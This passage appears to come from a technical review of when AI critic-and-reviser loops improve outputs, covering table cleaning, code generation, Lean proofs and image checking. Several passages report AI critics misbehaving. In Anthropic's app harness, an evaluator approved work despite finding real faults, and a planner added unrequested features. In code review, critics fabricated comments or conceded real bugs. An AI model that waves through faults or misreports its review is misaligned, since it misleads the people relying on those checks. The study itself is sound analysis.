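The condition treats an output as a set of items, such as flagged cells or cleaning operations, and uses three probabilities:

- *p*_g is the probability that the proposer got an item right.
- *p*_c is the probability that the critic judges an item correctly.
- *p*_r is the probability that the reviser's replacement is right, given that the critic has caught a real error.

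Each item then falls into one of four cases.

| Item | Critic | Effect | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Objects | Repaired if the replacement is right | (1 − *p*_g) × *p*_c × *p*_r |
| Wrong | Approves | Stays wrong | None |
| Right | Approves | Stays right | None |
| Right | Objects | Becomes wrong | *p*_g × (1 − *p*_c) |

Critique helps when the gain in the first row exceeds the loss in the last:

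(1 − *p*_g) × *p*_c × *p*_r > *p*_g × (1 − *p*_c)

Suppose a proposer gets 80% of items right and a critic judges 90% of them correctly. If half of the replacements are right, the gain is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 and the loss is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so critique raises accuracy by one point. If only one replacement in five is right, the gain falls to 0.036 while the loss stays at 0.08. Critique then lowers accuracy by more than four points, even though the critic's judgments are more accurate than the proposer's outputs.

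Parmar and colleagues estimate *p*_r at about 1 for error detection, where the only repair needed is to withdraw a false flag. Their estimates are about 0.5 for correcting a faulty cell and 0.2 for open-ended generation. These figures are rough, but their ranking is plausible.

The derivation assumes that the reviser is equally likely to accept a true objection and a false one. The acceptance rate therefore multiplies both sides of the condition and cannot change which is larger. A reviser that accepts true objections more often than false ones does better than the condition predicts.

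A second formula extends the condition from single items to whole outputs, but it is harder to defend. It multiplies the balance of gain and loss by 1 − ρβ, where ρ measures how much the items depend on one another and β is the number of further items that one bad critique corrupts. Parmar and colleagues use the formula to explain why errors do more harm when they spread through a workflow. But when ρ and β are small, the factor is below 1, so it shrinks the predicted loss. If the items are fully dependent and β is about 1.3, as Parmar and colleagues estimate, the factor is negative and turns a predicted loss into a gain. The condition for single items does not depend on this formula.

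### Misses and false alarms

A single number for the critic's accuracy hides an important difference. A critic can miss an error or object to something correct, and only the second mistake makes the output worse. Write *s* for the share of errors that the critic catches and *f* for the share of correct items to which it objects. The condition becomes:

(1 − *p*_g) × *s* × *p*_r > *p*_g × *f*

The original version sets *s* to *p*_c and *f* to 1 − *p*_c, which fails badly for a critic that approves everything. If 80% of items are right, such a critic judges 80% of items correctly, so *p*_c is 0.8. With *p*_r at 0.5, the original condition gives a gain of 0.08 and a loss of 0.16, even though this critic changes nothing.

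The three hypothetical critics below all judge 90% of items correctly when 80% are right, but their effects differ.

| Critic | Errors caught | Correct items challenged | Net effect, *p*_r = 0.5 | Net effect, *p*_r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 0% | +5.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Balanced | 90% | 10% | +1.0 | −4.4 |
| Eager | 100% | 12.5% | 0.0 | −6.0 |

The cautious critic is the best of the three in both cases, although it misses half of the errors. A prompt that tells a critic to challenge everything makes it behave more like the critic in the bottom row.

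Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured repair and damage separately for 29 open-weight models that revised their own answers without outside help. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its correct ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers, but spoiled 19.1% of its correct ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers were right.

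That starting score looks oddly low for the model. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the repairs may have fixed the format, as with Gemini's tables. The comparison still shows that a change in accuracy is a poor measure of a critic, because the model with the safer revisions lost accuracy while the one that changed nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones gained it.

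### Several rounds

The benefit condition covers one round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a paper mostly about fair baselines (53 of the 123 multi-agent wins it audited disappear against repeated sampling), has a simple model of what happens over many. In each round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability *r*, the repair rate, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability *d*, the damage rate. If *p*ₜ is the accuracy before round *t*, then:

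*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ + (1 − *p*ₜ) × *r* − *p*ₜ × *d*

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at:

*p*\* = *r* / (*r* + *d*)

If *r* + *d* is at most 1, accuracy moves steadily towards *p*\* from either side. Each round multiplies the distance to *p*\* by 1 − *r* − *d*, so the quality of the first draft affects only how many rounds it takes to get close to *p*\*.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi developed the model for agents that exchange answers. Neither paper applies it to a critic and a reviser, so doing so here is an inference, but the terms match. The repair rate is *p*_c × *p*_r and the damage rate is 1 − *p*_c. With *p*_c at 0.9, the fixed point is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, when half of the replacements are right (*p*_r = 0.5), and 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64, when one in five is (*p*_r = 0.2). The benefit condition is then met when the first draft's accuracy is below the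 fixed point.

| Round | *p*_r = 0.5, good first draft | *p*_r = 0.2, good first draft | *p*_r = 0.2, poor first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 80.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 75.6% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 72.4% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 70.2% | 51.5% |
| Limit | 81.8% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

These figures depend on both rates staying constant, and there is some evidence that they can. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation for a single model that revises its own answers. They used rates estimated from one round to predict accuracy in the next few, and the predictions closely matched the measurements for eight models on eight datasets. For Llama3-8B, they also varied the accuracy of the first answers from 0% to 100%, and the final accuracy was the same each time.

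But in those experiments, the model saw only its latest answer, and the prompt just repeated the question. A loop for structured outputs often keeps the whole history, so a critic may repeat an old objection or stop raising it. The repair rate will also tend to fall as the easy errors are fixed, leaving the hard ones.

The stopping rule matters even more. The two-rate model assumes that every output can be damaged in every round, but many loops stop once the critic approves. In the case that declines to 64%, about 89% of items end up right if each leaves the loop on approval and the critic's mistakes are independent from round to round. Most correct items leave in the first round, and most wrong ones are sent back until a replacement succeeds. The independence assumption is optimistic, since a model that misreads an output once will probably misread it again. Even so, a critic that does harm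 when it reviews every output in every round may be useful when its approval is final.

Filtering the edits helps for a similar reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that *p*\* approaches 1 as a verifier blocks more of the harmful edits. In the declining example, a test that let through every good edit and only a tenth of the harmful ones would raise the fixed point from 64% to about 95%. The test would have to block just over 55% of the harmful edits for the first round to repair more than it damages.

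The fixed point is weak evidence of why answers changed. If a model ignores the critique and draws a fresh answer each time, it will turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, and the estimated fixed point will equal its average accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). On hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, its accuracy barely moved (35.0% to 34.5%), although it spoiled more than a third of its correct answers and repaired about a fifth of its wrong ones. Testing whether a critique has any influence therefore requires a control run in which the reviser gets no critique.

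### Outputs that a critic can check

A follow-up experiment on the MaTElDa tables shows that critique can help with generating outputs, although the first results suggested that it helps with finding errors and hurts generation. When Claude had to generate corrected values for faulty cells, critique raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.467 and gave the better result on 76 of 100 tables. Qwen3's F1 rose from 0.136 to 0.238. Critique made no difference when Claude had to locate a single error, and it lowered Claude's accuracy from 0.920 to 0.770 when the task was to give a single description of the data.

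Parmar and colleagues conclude that critique helps when the critic can check each item separately against the table. A critic can easily confirm a misspelt city name from the rest of the column, but it has nothing as definite to check a summary of the whole table against. The repair scores are almost the same as the detection scores, which suggests that the main difficulty was finding the faulty cells.

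The wording of the critic's instructions did not remove the difference between tasks. The team tried six prompts, with these changes in points from a single model's score:

| Critic's instructions | Workflows | Missing values | Detection, MaTElDa | Detection, MMTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors, challenge every claim | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | −2.0 |
| Adversarial language removed | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 | +1.0 |
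| Check the facts | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 | +1.0 |
| Act as a collaborator | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 | +4.0 |
| Follow a checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 |
| Minimal instructions | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 | −16.0 |

All six prompts made the model worse at filling in missing values and better at finding errors in MaTElDa. But a critic can also hurt detection, as in the last column, where the critic with minimal instructions lost 16 points. Some cells in the table are based on only 20 tasks, so the ranking of the prompts is unreliable.

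One item on the critic's checklist was whether a value already exists in the table. This check can expose an invented value, but it can also reject a correct one, because the value missing from a cell may not appear anywhere else in the table. It led the critic to reject 66.3% of valid answers.

Repeated sampling did not reproduce the detection gain. The team drew five independent answers from Claude for each MaTElDa table and kept the cells that a majority flagged. F1 was 0.176, slightly below the 0.191 of a single answer. The samples tended to miss the same cells, and majority voting discarded correct flags that appeared in only one or two of them. Debate used more than twice as many tokens as the five samples, so the comparison was not compute-matched. Still, going from three samples to five brought no improvement, and more samples would probably miss the same cells.

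### Tools, a second agent and a demand for evidence

Parmar and colleagues next let the critic run Python code on the table, so that it could test an objection before making it. They also tried an evidence rule, under which the reviser acts only on objections that cite specific data. These are Claude's workflow scores:

| Set-up | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.814 | |
| One model that runs code to check its own workflow | 0.801 | −1.3 |
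| Critic without code | 0.743 | −7.0 |
| Critic with code | 0.817 | +0.3 |
| Critic with code, plus the evidence rule | 0.867 | +5.3 |

Code alone did not help, a critic alone made results worse (−7.0), and the full combination beat the single model (+5.3). Only the last two changes are statistically significant. Parmar and colleagues take this as proof that a separate critic is essential.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that code made the critic's objections much less harmful. The paper presents a two-by-two design, with or without a critic and with or without code, but the best-performing version also has the evidence rule. In the like-for-like comparison, where both have code, the critic is ahead of the single model by only 1.6 points. The last five points may owe as much to the evidence rule as to the second agent, because no single model was tested with that rule.

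In the transcript study, the evidence rule cut the share of objections the reviser accepted from 95.3% to 60.3%, and the reviser mostly rejected unfounded ones. This selectiveness matters more than the lower acceptance rate. Qwen3 accepted only about 60% of objections without the rule, yet a critic without code lowered its workflow score by 11.4 points, more than it lowered Claude's.

Zhang tried to protect correct answers at an earlier stage, with a classifier that uses the first answer to decide whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For a Qwen3 coding model on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision eliminated the whole gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it is unclear whether all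 the classifiers were evaluated on fresh test data.

The single model's failure to improve its own work matches earlier results. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, but rose to 89.7% when the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, which corresponds to a low *p*_c in the benefit condition.

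Huang and colleagues also reran the debate method of Du and colleagues on the full set of mathematics problems. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and a majority vote 88.2%. They also revisited Self-Refine's gain in writing sentences with required keywords, a test that bears directly on intent. They found that the initial prompt had not clearly asked for all of the words, so the critic had been making up for a poor instruction. A clearer prompt scored 81.8% without revision, and adding Self-Refine's revision step lowered this to 75.1%.

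Their title no longer holds for every task. Stav and colleagues tested five newer models on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction raised every model's score, in one case from 75.6% to 93.6%, and spoiled at most 2.1% of the answers. On two sets of broader reasoning and knowledge questions, it spoiled up to 13.25%. Across the subtasks of one of these sets, self-correction helped more where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). This correlation is approximate because language models rated how easy each subtask was to verify.

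These results fit the repair experiment. A model can find its own errors when the task provides a definite test, and a second agent adds little if it has no better evidence than the first. The strongest model gained least, partly because it had few errors to repair. On Zhang's benchmarks, which include many answers without a definite test, revision still lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

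### The nineteen published comparisons

Parmar and colleagues report that their condition correctly predicts the direction of the effect for all nine task types in their study and produces no false positives in 19 comparisons from eight published papers. However, the predictions came after the results, so they are weaker support for a general rule than advance predictions would be.

For the published comparisons, they label *p*_c "high" or "low" and give *p*_r a rough value of 1 or 0.5. The main table shows ten of the 19 comparisons and has no column for *p*_g. Nobody can evaluate the inequality without *p*_g and with only a word for *p*_c. In practice, the prediction is that debate helps where the labeller thinks a critic could check the answer.

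The outcomes had already been published when the team chose the labels, and the paper describes no blind labelling. Parmar and colleagues state a safeguard against circular reasoning, but it covers a separate score based on the task's description, not *p*_c or *p*_r.

Some of the labels are open to argument. Translation gets a high *p*_c although it has no test suite and rarely has one correct answer. Arithmetic and grade-school mathematics get a high *p*_c because a computer can check each step, but a particular critic may not check them well. The agents in Du and colleagues' study had no calculator and only read one another's solutions, and GPT-4 made its answers to the same kind of problem worse by reviewing them.

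The claim of zero false positives also uses the term loosely. A false positive would normally be a case where the condition predicts a benefit and none appears. Parmar and colleagues acknowledge such cases and attribute them to proposers that were already accurate. They found no significant benefit where they had predicted none, but that would be a false negative. Two of the ten comparisons in the table pair the prediction "hurts/neutral" with the outcome "mixed", which would be hard to count as a failure of the prediction.

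The test on their own data has similar problems. The threshold for "high" critic accuracy varies by task. For matching records, where the proposer is right 98% of the time, the critic must be right more than 98% of the time to help. For detecting errors in MaTElDa, the condition holds for any critic that is right more than about 19% of the time. Several of the effects are also too small to distinguish from zero, so predicting their sign correctly is weak evidence.

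In a further check, the team did assign values to *p*_c. For detection, they used the precision of the debate's final output, 0.685, and compared it with the single model's precision of 0.279. Because this value measures the debate's outcome, any debate that improved precision would have passed the check. They also simplified the rule to "debate helps if *p*_c exceeds *p*_g", which follows from the condition only when every repair succeeds. The example with *p*_c at 0.9, *p*_g at 0.8 and *p*_r at 0.2 satisfies the simplified rule but still loses 4.4 points.

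None of this refutes the inequality, which follows arithmetically from its assumptions, but it is unclear whether anyone can estimate its terms well enough to predict a new case. A fair test would run the critic on a small sample with known answers, count its misses, false alarms and successful repairs, and record a prediction before running the loop on the rest. For filling in missing values, the study already provides most of these counts. Debate repaired one of Claude's 12 wrong answers and spoiled seven of its 38 correct ones. If those rates held on new questions, critique would help only a proposer that was right less than about 31% of the time. Claude was right 76% of the time before debate.

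## Code: critics that run the program

Most of the critics described so far could only read an output, but a critic of code can also run it. A compiler or interpreter reports where a program breaks the rules of the language or crashes. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. In a browser session, a critic can click through an application as a user would and find faults that produce no error message, such as a button that does nothing.

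None of these methods gives the critic the correct result to compare against. Suppose the request to sort customers by last purchase comes from a shop that wants to phone the people who have stayed away longest, but the model puts the most recent buyers first. If the same model writes the tests, they will probably check for that order too, and the program will pass. The program may also crash, because some customers have never bought anything and Python cannot compare a missing date with a real one. The quickest fix is to drop those customers, which removes the error but takes the list further from the intent, since the shop may want to phone them most of all.

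A separate test writer helps only if it misreads different requests from the programmer. Suppose each misreads 20% of requests, and each request has only one wrong reading. A wrong program passes the tests on 20% of requests if they always misread the same ones, but on only 4% if their mistakes are independent. With independent mistakes, a wrong program fails the tests on 16% of requests, but a correct program fails on another 16%, so a reviser that always changed the program to pass the tests would break as many programs as it repaired.

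*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, makes the same distinction. It counts tests, logs and formal specifications as code, but not human intent. Its open problems include whether a set of tests is good enough to decide correctness, and how to verify meaning that running the code doesn't reveal.

### A specification, a contract and a browser

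In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a system that builds whole web applications. It has a planner, a generator (the proposer and reviser) and an evaluator (the critic), and it works in five steps:

1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It describes the product and the overall design but leaves out fine technical detail, because a mistake there would spread into everything built on it.
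2. The generator proposes what to build in the next stage and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract". No code exists yet.
3. The generator writes the code, checks its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator operates the running application through Playwright, a tool that controls a browser. It also tests the server and the contents of the database.
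5. The evaluator grades the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails, and the generator tries again with a detailed list of faults.

The main example was a request for a retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the game's small images), behaviours for the characters and a playable test mode. The planner turned this into 16 features over ten stages. The contract for the third stage alone had 27 criteria. Three of the evaluator's findings show how specific its criticism was:

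| Agreed criterion | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the rectangle tool fills an area with tiles | Tiles appeared only where the drag began and ended |
| A user can select and delete a character's starting point | The delete key needed two values, and a click set only one |
| Animation frames can be reordered through the server | The server read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

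The contract makes criticism testable, but the two models that agree on it get no input from the user. If the planner misreads the request, the generator can build the wrong thing and the evaluator can approve it. The planner also added features that were not in the request, such as music and an AI level designer. Rajasekaran had told the planner to be ambitious and look for uses of AI, so he was happy with the additions, but another user might not have been.

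For comparison, he gave the same request to a single agent. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appeared but did not respond to the controls |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | Playable, with faulty physics and a wall that blocked the way |

The full system clearly produced the better game maker, but the comparison does not show why. It covers one request, Rajasekaran judged the results himself, and the full system cost 22 times as much to run. He reports no run in which a single agent had the same budget or worked from the planner's specification.

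At first, Rajasekaran saw the evaluator find real faults, dismiss them as unimportant and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. He read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt, repeating this several times before its grading seemed reasonable. The prompt therefore came to reflect his own view of good software. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. These failures are all missed errors, and he gives no count of false alarms, which matter just as much in the benefit condition.

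For a second version, Rajasekaran switched to the newer Claude Opus 4.6, dropped the stages and had the evaluator test the finished application. He asked for a music production program that runs in a browser, which took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
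| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

The three evaluations made up 8% of the cost, while the two rebuilds that followed criticism made up 34%. A false objection in such a system is expensive mainly because of the rework it causes.

The first evaluation found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. The second found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. A compiler would have accepted code with these faults, but the evaluator could recognise them because the specification required the missing functions. It could not judge the music in a comparable way because Claude cannot hear.

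Rajasekaran found that the newer model could do more without help. The evaluator still helped with harder parts of a build, but it was "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the model already did reliably, as the benefit condition predicts when the first draft is usually right. He describes an impression and gives no measurements.

An earlier web design experiment, which ran a generator and evaluator for 5 to 15 rounds, gives two more reasons for caution. Rajasekaran often preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. Even the first page, which the generator wrote before receiving any criticism, was better than one from a model without the grading criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the generator what the evaluator would look for.

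### Debating the plan

A mistaken plan is easier to change before the code is written. *Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DebateCoder, whose agents do most of their discussion at this stage. It uses Pangu-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, in every role.

Three agents each write a plan. One represents the user and looks at completeness and ease of use, another looks at algorithms and speed, and the third looks at errors and unusual inputs. Each agent gives its plan a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the average is above 95, the system skips the debate. Otherwise, each agent reads all the plans and rewrites its own, for up to three rounds in total. Another agent merges the final plans, and a coding agent writes the program.

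At the end, the system runs the program on the sample tests. If the program fails, a reviewer receives the problem, the code and the test log, explains the failure, and proposes a repair, which a debugging agent carries out.

The team tested DebateCoder on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, and on extended versions (ET) with more tests. They compared it with a single answer and with MapCoder, an earlier multi-agent system. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

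| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval ET | MBPP | MBPP ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 59.15 | 53.04 | 28.46 | 17.38 |
| MapCoder | 61.59 | 53.66 | 65.49 | 43.07 |
| DebateCoder | 70.12 | 60.98 | 63.22 | 41.31 |

On MBPP, both multi-agent systems more than doubled the single model's score, and the one without DebateCoder's debate did slightly better. Both systems probably improved so much because a failed test reveals details missing from MBPP's very short requests, such as the expected form of the answer. If so, the tests supply part of the intent as well as checking the code.

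The ablation on HumanEval also favours execution. Since the benchmark has 164 problems, the percentages convert to whole problems:

| Version | Solved, % | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 59.15 | 97 |
| Debated plan, no debugging | 64.02 | 105 |
| Debugging agent only | 61.59 | 101 |
| Reviewer and debugging agent | 67.07 | 110 |
| Everything | 70.12 | 115 |

Explaining a test failure before repairing it solved nine more problems than repairing it directly. Adding the debated plan as well solved another five, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in a test of this size.

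It is also unclear how much the agents debated. DebateCoder made an average of 8.12 model calls per HumanEval problem. The published prompts suggest that each agent scores its plan in a separate call. If so, three plans, three scores, one merger and one program take eight calls, leaving almost none for debate or debugging. If each agent instead writes its plan and score in one call, the minimum is five, and the remaining three would allow about one round of debate per problem. Either way, much of the gain credited to debate may come from merging three plans.

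Zhang, Liu and colleagues emphasise that DebateCoder makes 35% fewer calls than MapCoder. But its calls are longer, so it uses about twice as many tokens (42,100 against 20,600 per HumanEval problem). Generating a single answer takes about 2,000 tokens, so a user could generate about twenty programs with the tokens used by one DebateCoder run and keep one that passes the sample tests. The comparison doesn't include this baseline.

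### Debating where the fault is

A bug report for a large program usually describes a symptom that several places in the code could have caused. In one report about Django, a web framework, users could no longer replace a method that displays a field's value. The fault was in the function that registers the field, which overwrote any method the user had defined, although the display method was the more obvious place to look.

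In *SWE-Debate*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that agents should debate where the fault is and how to repair it. Their system first maps which functions, classes and files depend on one another. Starting from up to five names in the report, it follows these dependencies to build up to 20 chains of related code. It keeps the longest chain and the five that differ most, and several agents vote on which one leads to the fault.

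Five agents then write repair plans for the winning chain. Each reads the others' plans, defends its own and revises it. A judge combines the revised plans into one, which an editing agent uses as the starting point for a search through possible changes.

SWE-Debate was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, where a repair must pass hidden tests. With DeepSeek-V3 in every role, it solved 207 issues (41.4%). The best single-agent systems using the same model solved 194 (38.8%), and SWE-Search, on which SWE-Debate is built, solved 35.4%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the lead over the best single-agent systems is only weak evidence that SWE-Debate is better.

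| Version | Solved, % |
|---|---|
| Full system | 41.4 |
| No debate | 37.2 |
| No repair plan | 35.4 |
| One chain instead of several | 31.4 |

Debate adds 4.2 points, but having several chains to choose from adds 10. The version with one chain scores lower than the version with no plan, apparently because an editing agent can recover more easily from having no plan than from one that directs it to the wrong place.

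The design allows the editing agent to run tests after each change, but Li, Gu and colleagues could not get the test environment working, so their results are for agents that read code without running tests. On a related set of 300 issues, the system identified the right files 81.67% of the time, compared with 67.00% for a single agent using the same model, so reading worked fairly well for finding the fault. Tests might have helped more with the repair.

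These scores are also old. In the next study, a plain coding agent using a newer model solved 71.6% of the same 500 issues without debate.

### A critic for the reviewer

In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a main agent writes the code, a reviewer lists its faults, and a critic checks the list. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds. The main agent edits the code only after they settle on a review, and the new version goes through the same process. The loop stops if the reviewer and critic agree at once that there are no faults.

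They built the method one step at a time on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The strongest competing method was MARS, in which three agents review separately and a fourth combines their reviews.

| Method | Agents | Solved, % | Hard problems solved, of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 77 | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77 | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77 | 36 |
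| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75 | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82 | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87 | 43 |

One or two reviewers made no difference. Adversarial Review's ten-point gain over a single reviewer may not come from the second critic, because it also lets the main agent edit and resubmit the code several times, while the single-reviewer version allows only one edit. A fair test would allow the same number of attempts with a single reviewer.

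On SWE-bench Verified, the agents could use tools and decide when to ask for a review. Adversarial Review solved 75.2% of the issues, MARS 72.6% and the plain agent 71.6%. Adversarial Review solved 18 more issues than the plain agent but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

Two cases show how the second critic can help or hurt. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, clearing a chart also erased the settings that hide some of its labels. The plain agent and MARS restored the settings afterwards, and both repairs failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake, but the critic objected, and the main agent removed the step that erased the settings. The resulting patch was less than half as long and passed the tests.

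The other case was a request to add one option to a table writer in Astropy, an astronomy library. The plain agent did this in 24 lines. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic did not reject the question as outside the request. The main agent then added a reading function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed. This kind of critique-induced confusion is hard to guard against because the reviewer's question was reasonable but unrelated to what the user wanted.

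### False alarms and faults of intent

Qiu and Gill also tested the reviews in isolation, on 100 real code changes from SWE-PRBench. They scored each method by F1, using GPT-5.2 to compare its comments with the human reviewer's.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Review, first version | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two separate reviewers | 0.503 |
| Adversarial Review, evidence required | 0.533 |

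The method that produced the best code at first produced the worst reviews. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and a few vague concerns. The critic accepted them all and added another, and GPT-5.2 classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In a second case, the critic found a real bug that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the review left the bug out. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus.

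In response, they changed the prompts so that the critic must agree, cite code that contradicts the reviewer, or state a concern that it cannot support with code. The reviewer must answer such a concern by citing code that confirms or refutes the suspected bug. F1 rose by 0.076, but they based the new rule on examples from the same 100 changes they used to test it, so the gain may be smaller on new changes.

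F1 is also a poor measure of false alarms. A reviewer that makes only valid comments but finds a third of the problems scores 0.5, the same as one that finds every problem but is wrong in two-thirds of its comments, though the two would affect a program very differently. The benchmark also counts a valid comment as wrong if the human reviewer did not make it. Qiu and Gill report the number of fabricated comments for only one case, so their study shows that false alarms occur but not how often.

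There is even less evidence on intent. None of these four projects separately counted the execution faults its critics found, where the program does not do what its author meant, and the intent faults, where the author misunderstood the request. The published examples suggest that critics can find a missing function if a specification or contract requires it. They provide less evidence on whether critics can find mistakes in the specification itself.

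A critic that runs the program can still miss usability problems. In Anthropic's game maker, users had to create sprites and characters before they could fill a level, but the interface didn't indicate this. Both the single agent's version and the version that went through planning and evaluation had this problem. Rajasekaran found it by using the program.

### Proof checkers and what a theorem says

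Formal proof is the extreme case of checking an output with a program. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, verifies every step. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone chose, a proof covers every case in the theorem. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If the formal version leaves out "positive", it is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and agents will waste time looking for a proof. If it includes a condition that no numbers can meet, it is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. The second mistake is more dangerous because the checker reports success, just as a test passes when it is based on the same misreading as the program.

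Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. A person supplied the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate theorems, 29,511 of which support the final result, and usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them.

This caught several false statements. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used in a larger proof), and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. That evening, Claude rechecked a second lemma it had approved, after another agent objected, and found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation.

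The agents were mainly checking whether statements were true, which is easier than checking whether they were faithful to the textbook theorems. Truth is enough for intermediate steps, because Lean verifies that they lead to the final theorem. But their names can be misleading, because the proof contains versions of famous theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others that cover only the cases it needs. The project's documentation warns against citing these as the general results.

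The final statement did have to be faithful. Anthropic's team used a separate program, comparator, to confirm that it was identical to the one in a short reference file that relies only on Mathlib, the mathematical community's shared library. They also derived Mathlib's own version of the theorem from theirs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, said after seeing the proof that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The comparison was possible because mathematicians had already agreed on a one-line statement of the theorem, and no such reference exists for a music program.

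A proof checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot, because of a bug that affected every stable version up to that one. Anthropic's team had also run their proof through nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's kernel, which accepted every step. Two independent checkers are unlikely to share a bug, but both would accept a valid proof of a badly chosen statement.

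*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) reports a second run, with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. The agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first run, and their proof was a seventh as long. This time, the researchers fixed the important statements in advance. They gave the agents the final theorem and 59 milestones in Lean, a one-line description of each, the definitions used in these statements, and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. A grader checked each proof when an agent submitted it to the shared code. The agents could still write their own lemmas, but a badly worded one could not change the meaning of any of the 60 theorems.

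## Images: critics that look at the picture

Image critics are vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input and answer in words. Systems use them because conventional programs cannot decide whether a picture shows "a mouse hidden by a key". The critic compares the picture with the prompt, and the system then revises the picture, the prompt, or a layout that specifies where each object goes.

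Prompts that combine several demands are the hardest. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) gives the example of two blue cubes to the left of a vase with no flowers, which tests counting, position and negation together. If a model met each demand 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all three only 51% of the time. In practice the demands also interfere with one another, so a model that gets the layout right may get the count wrong.

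### Four actions for the critic

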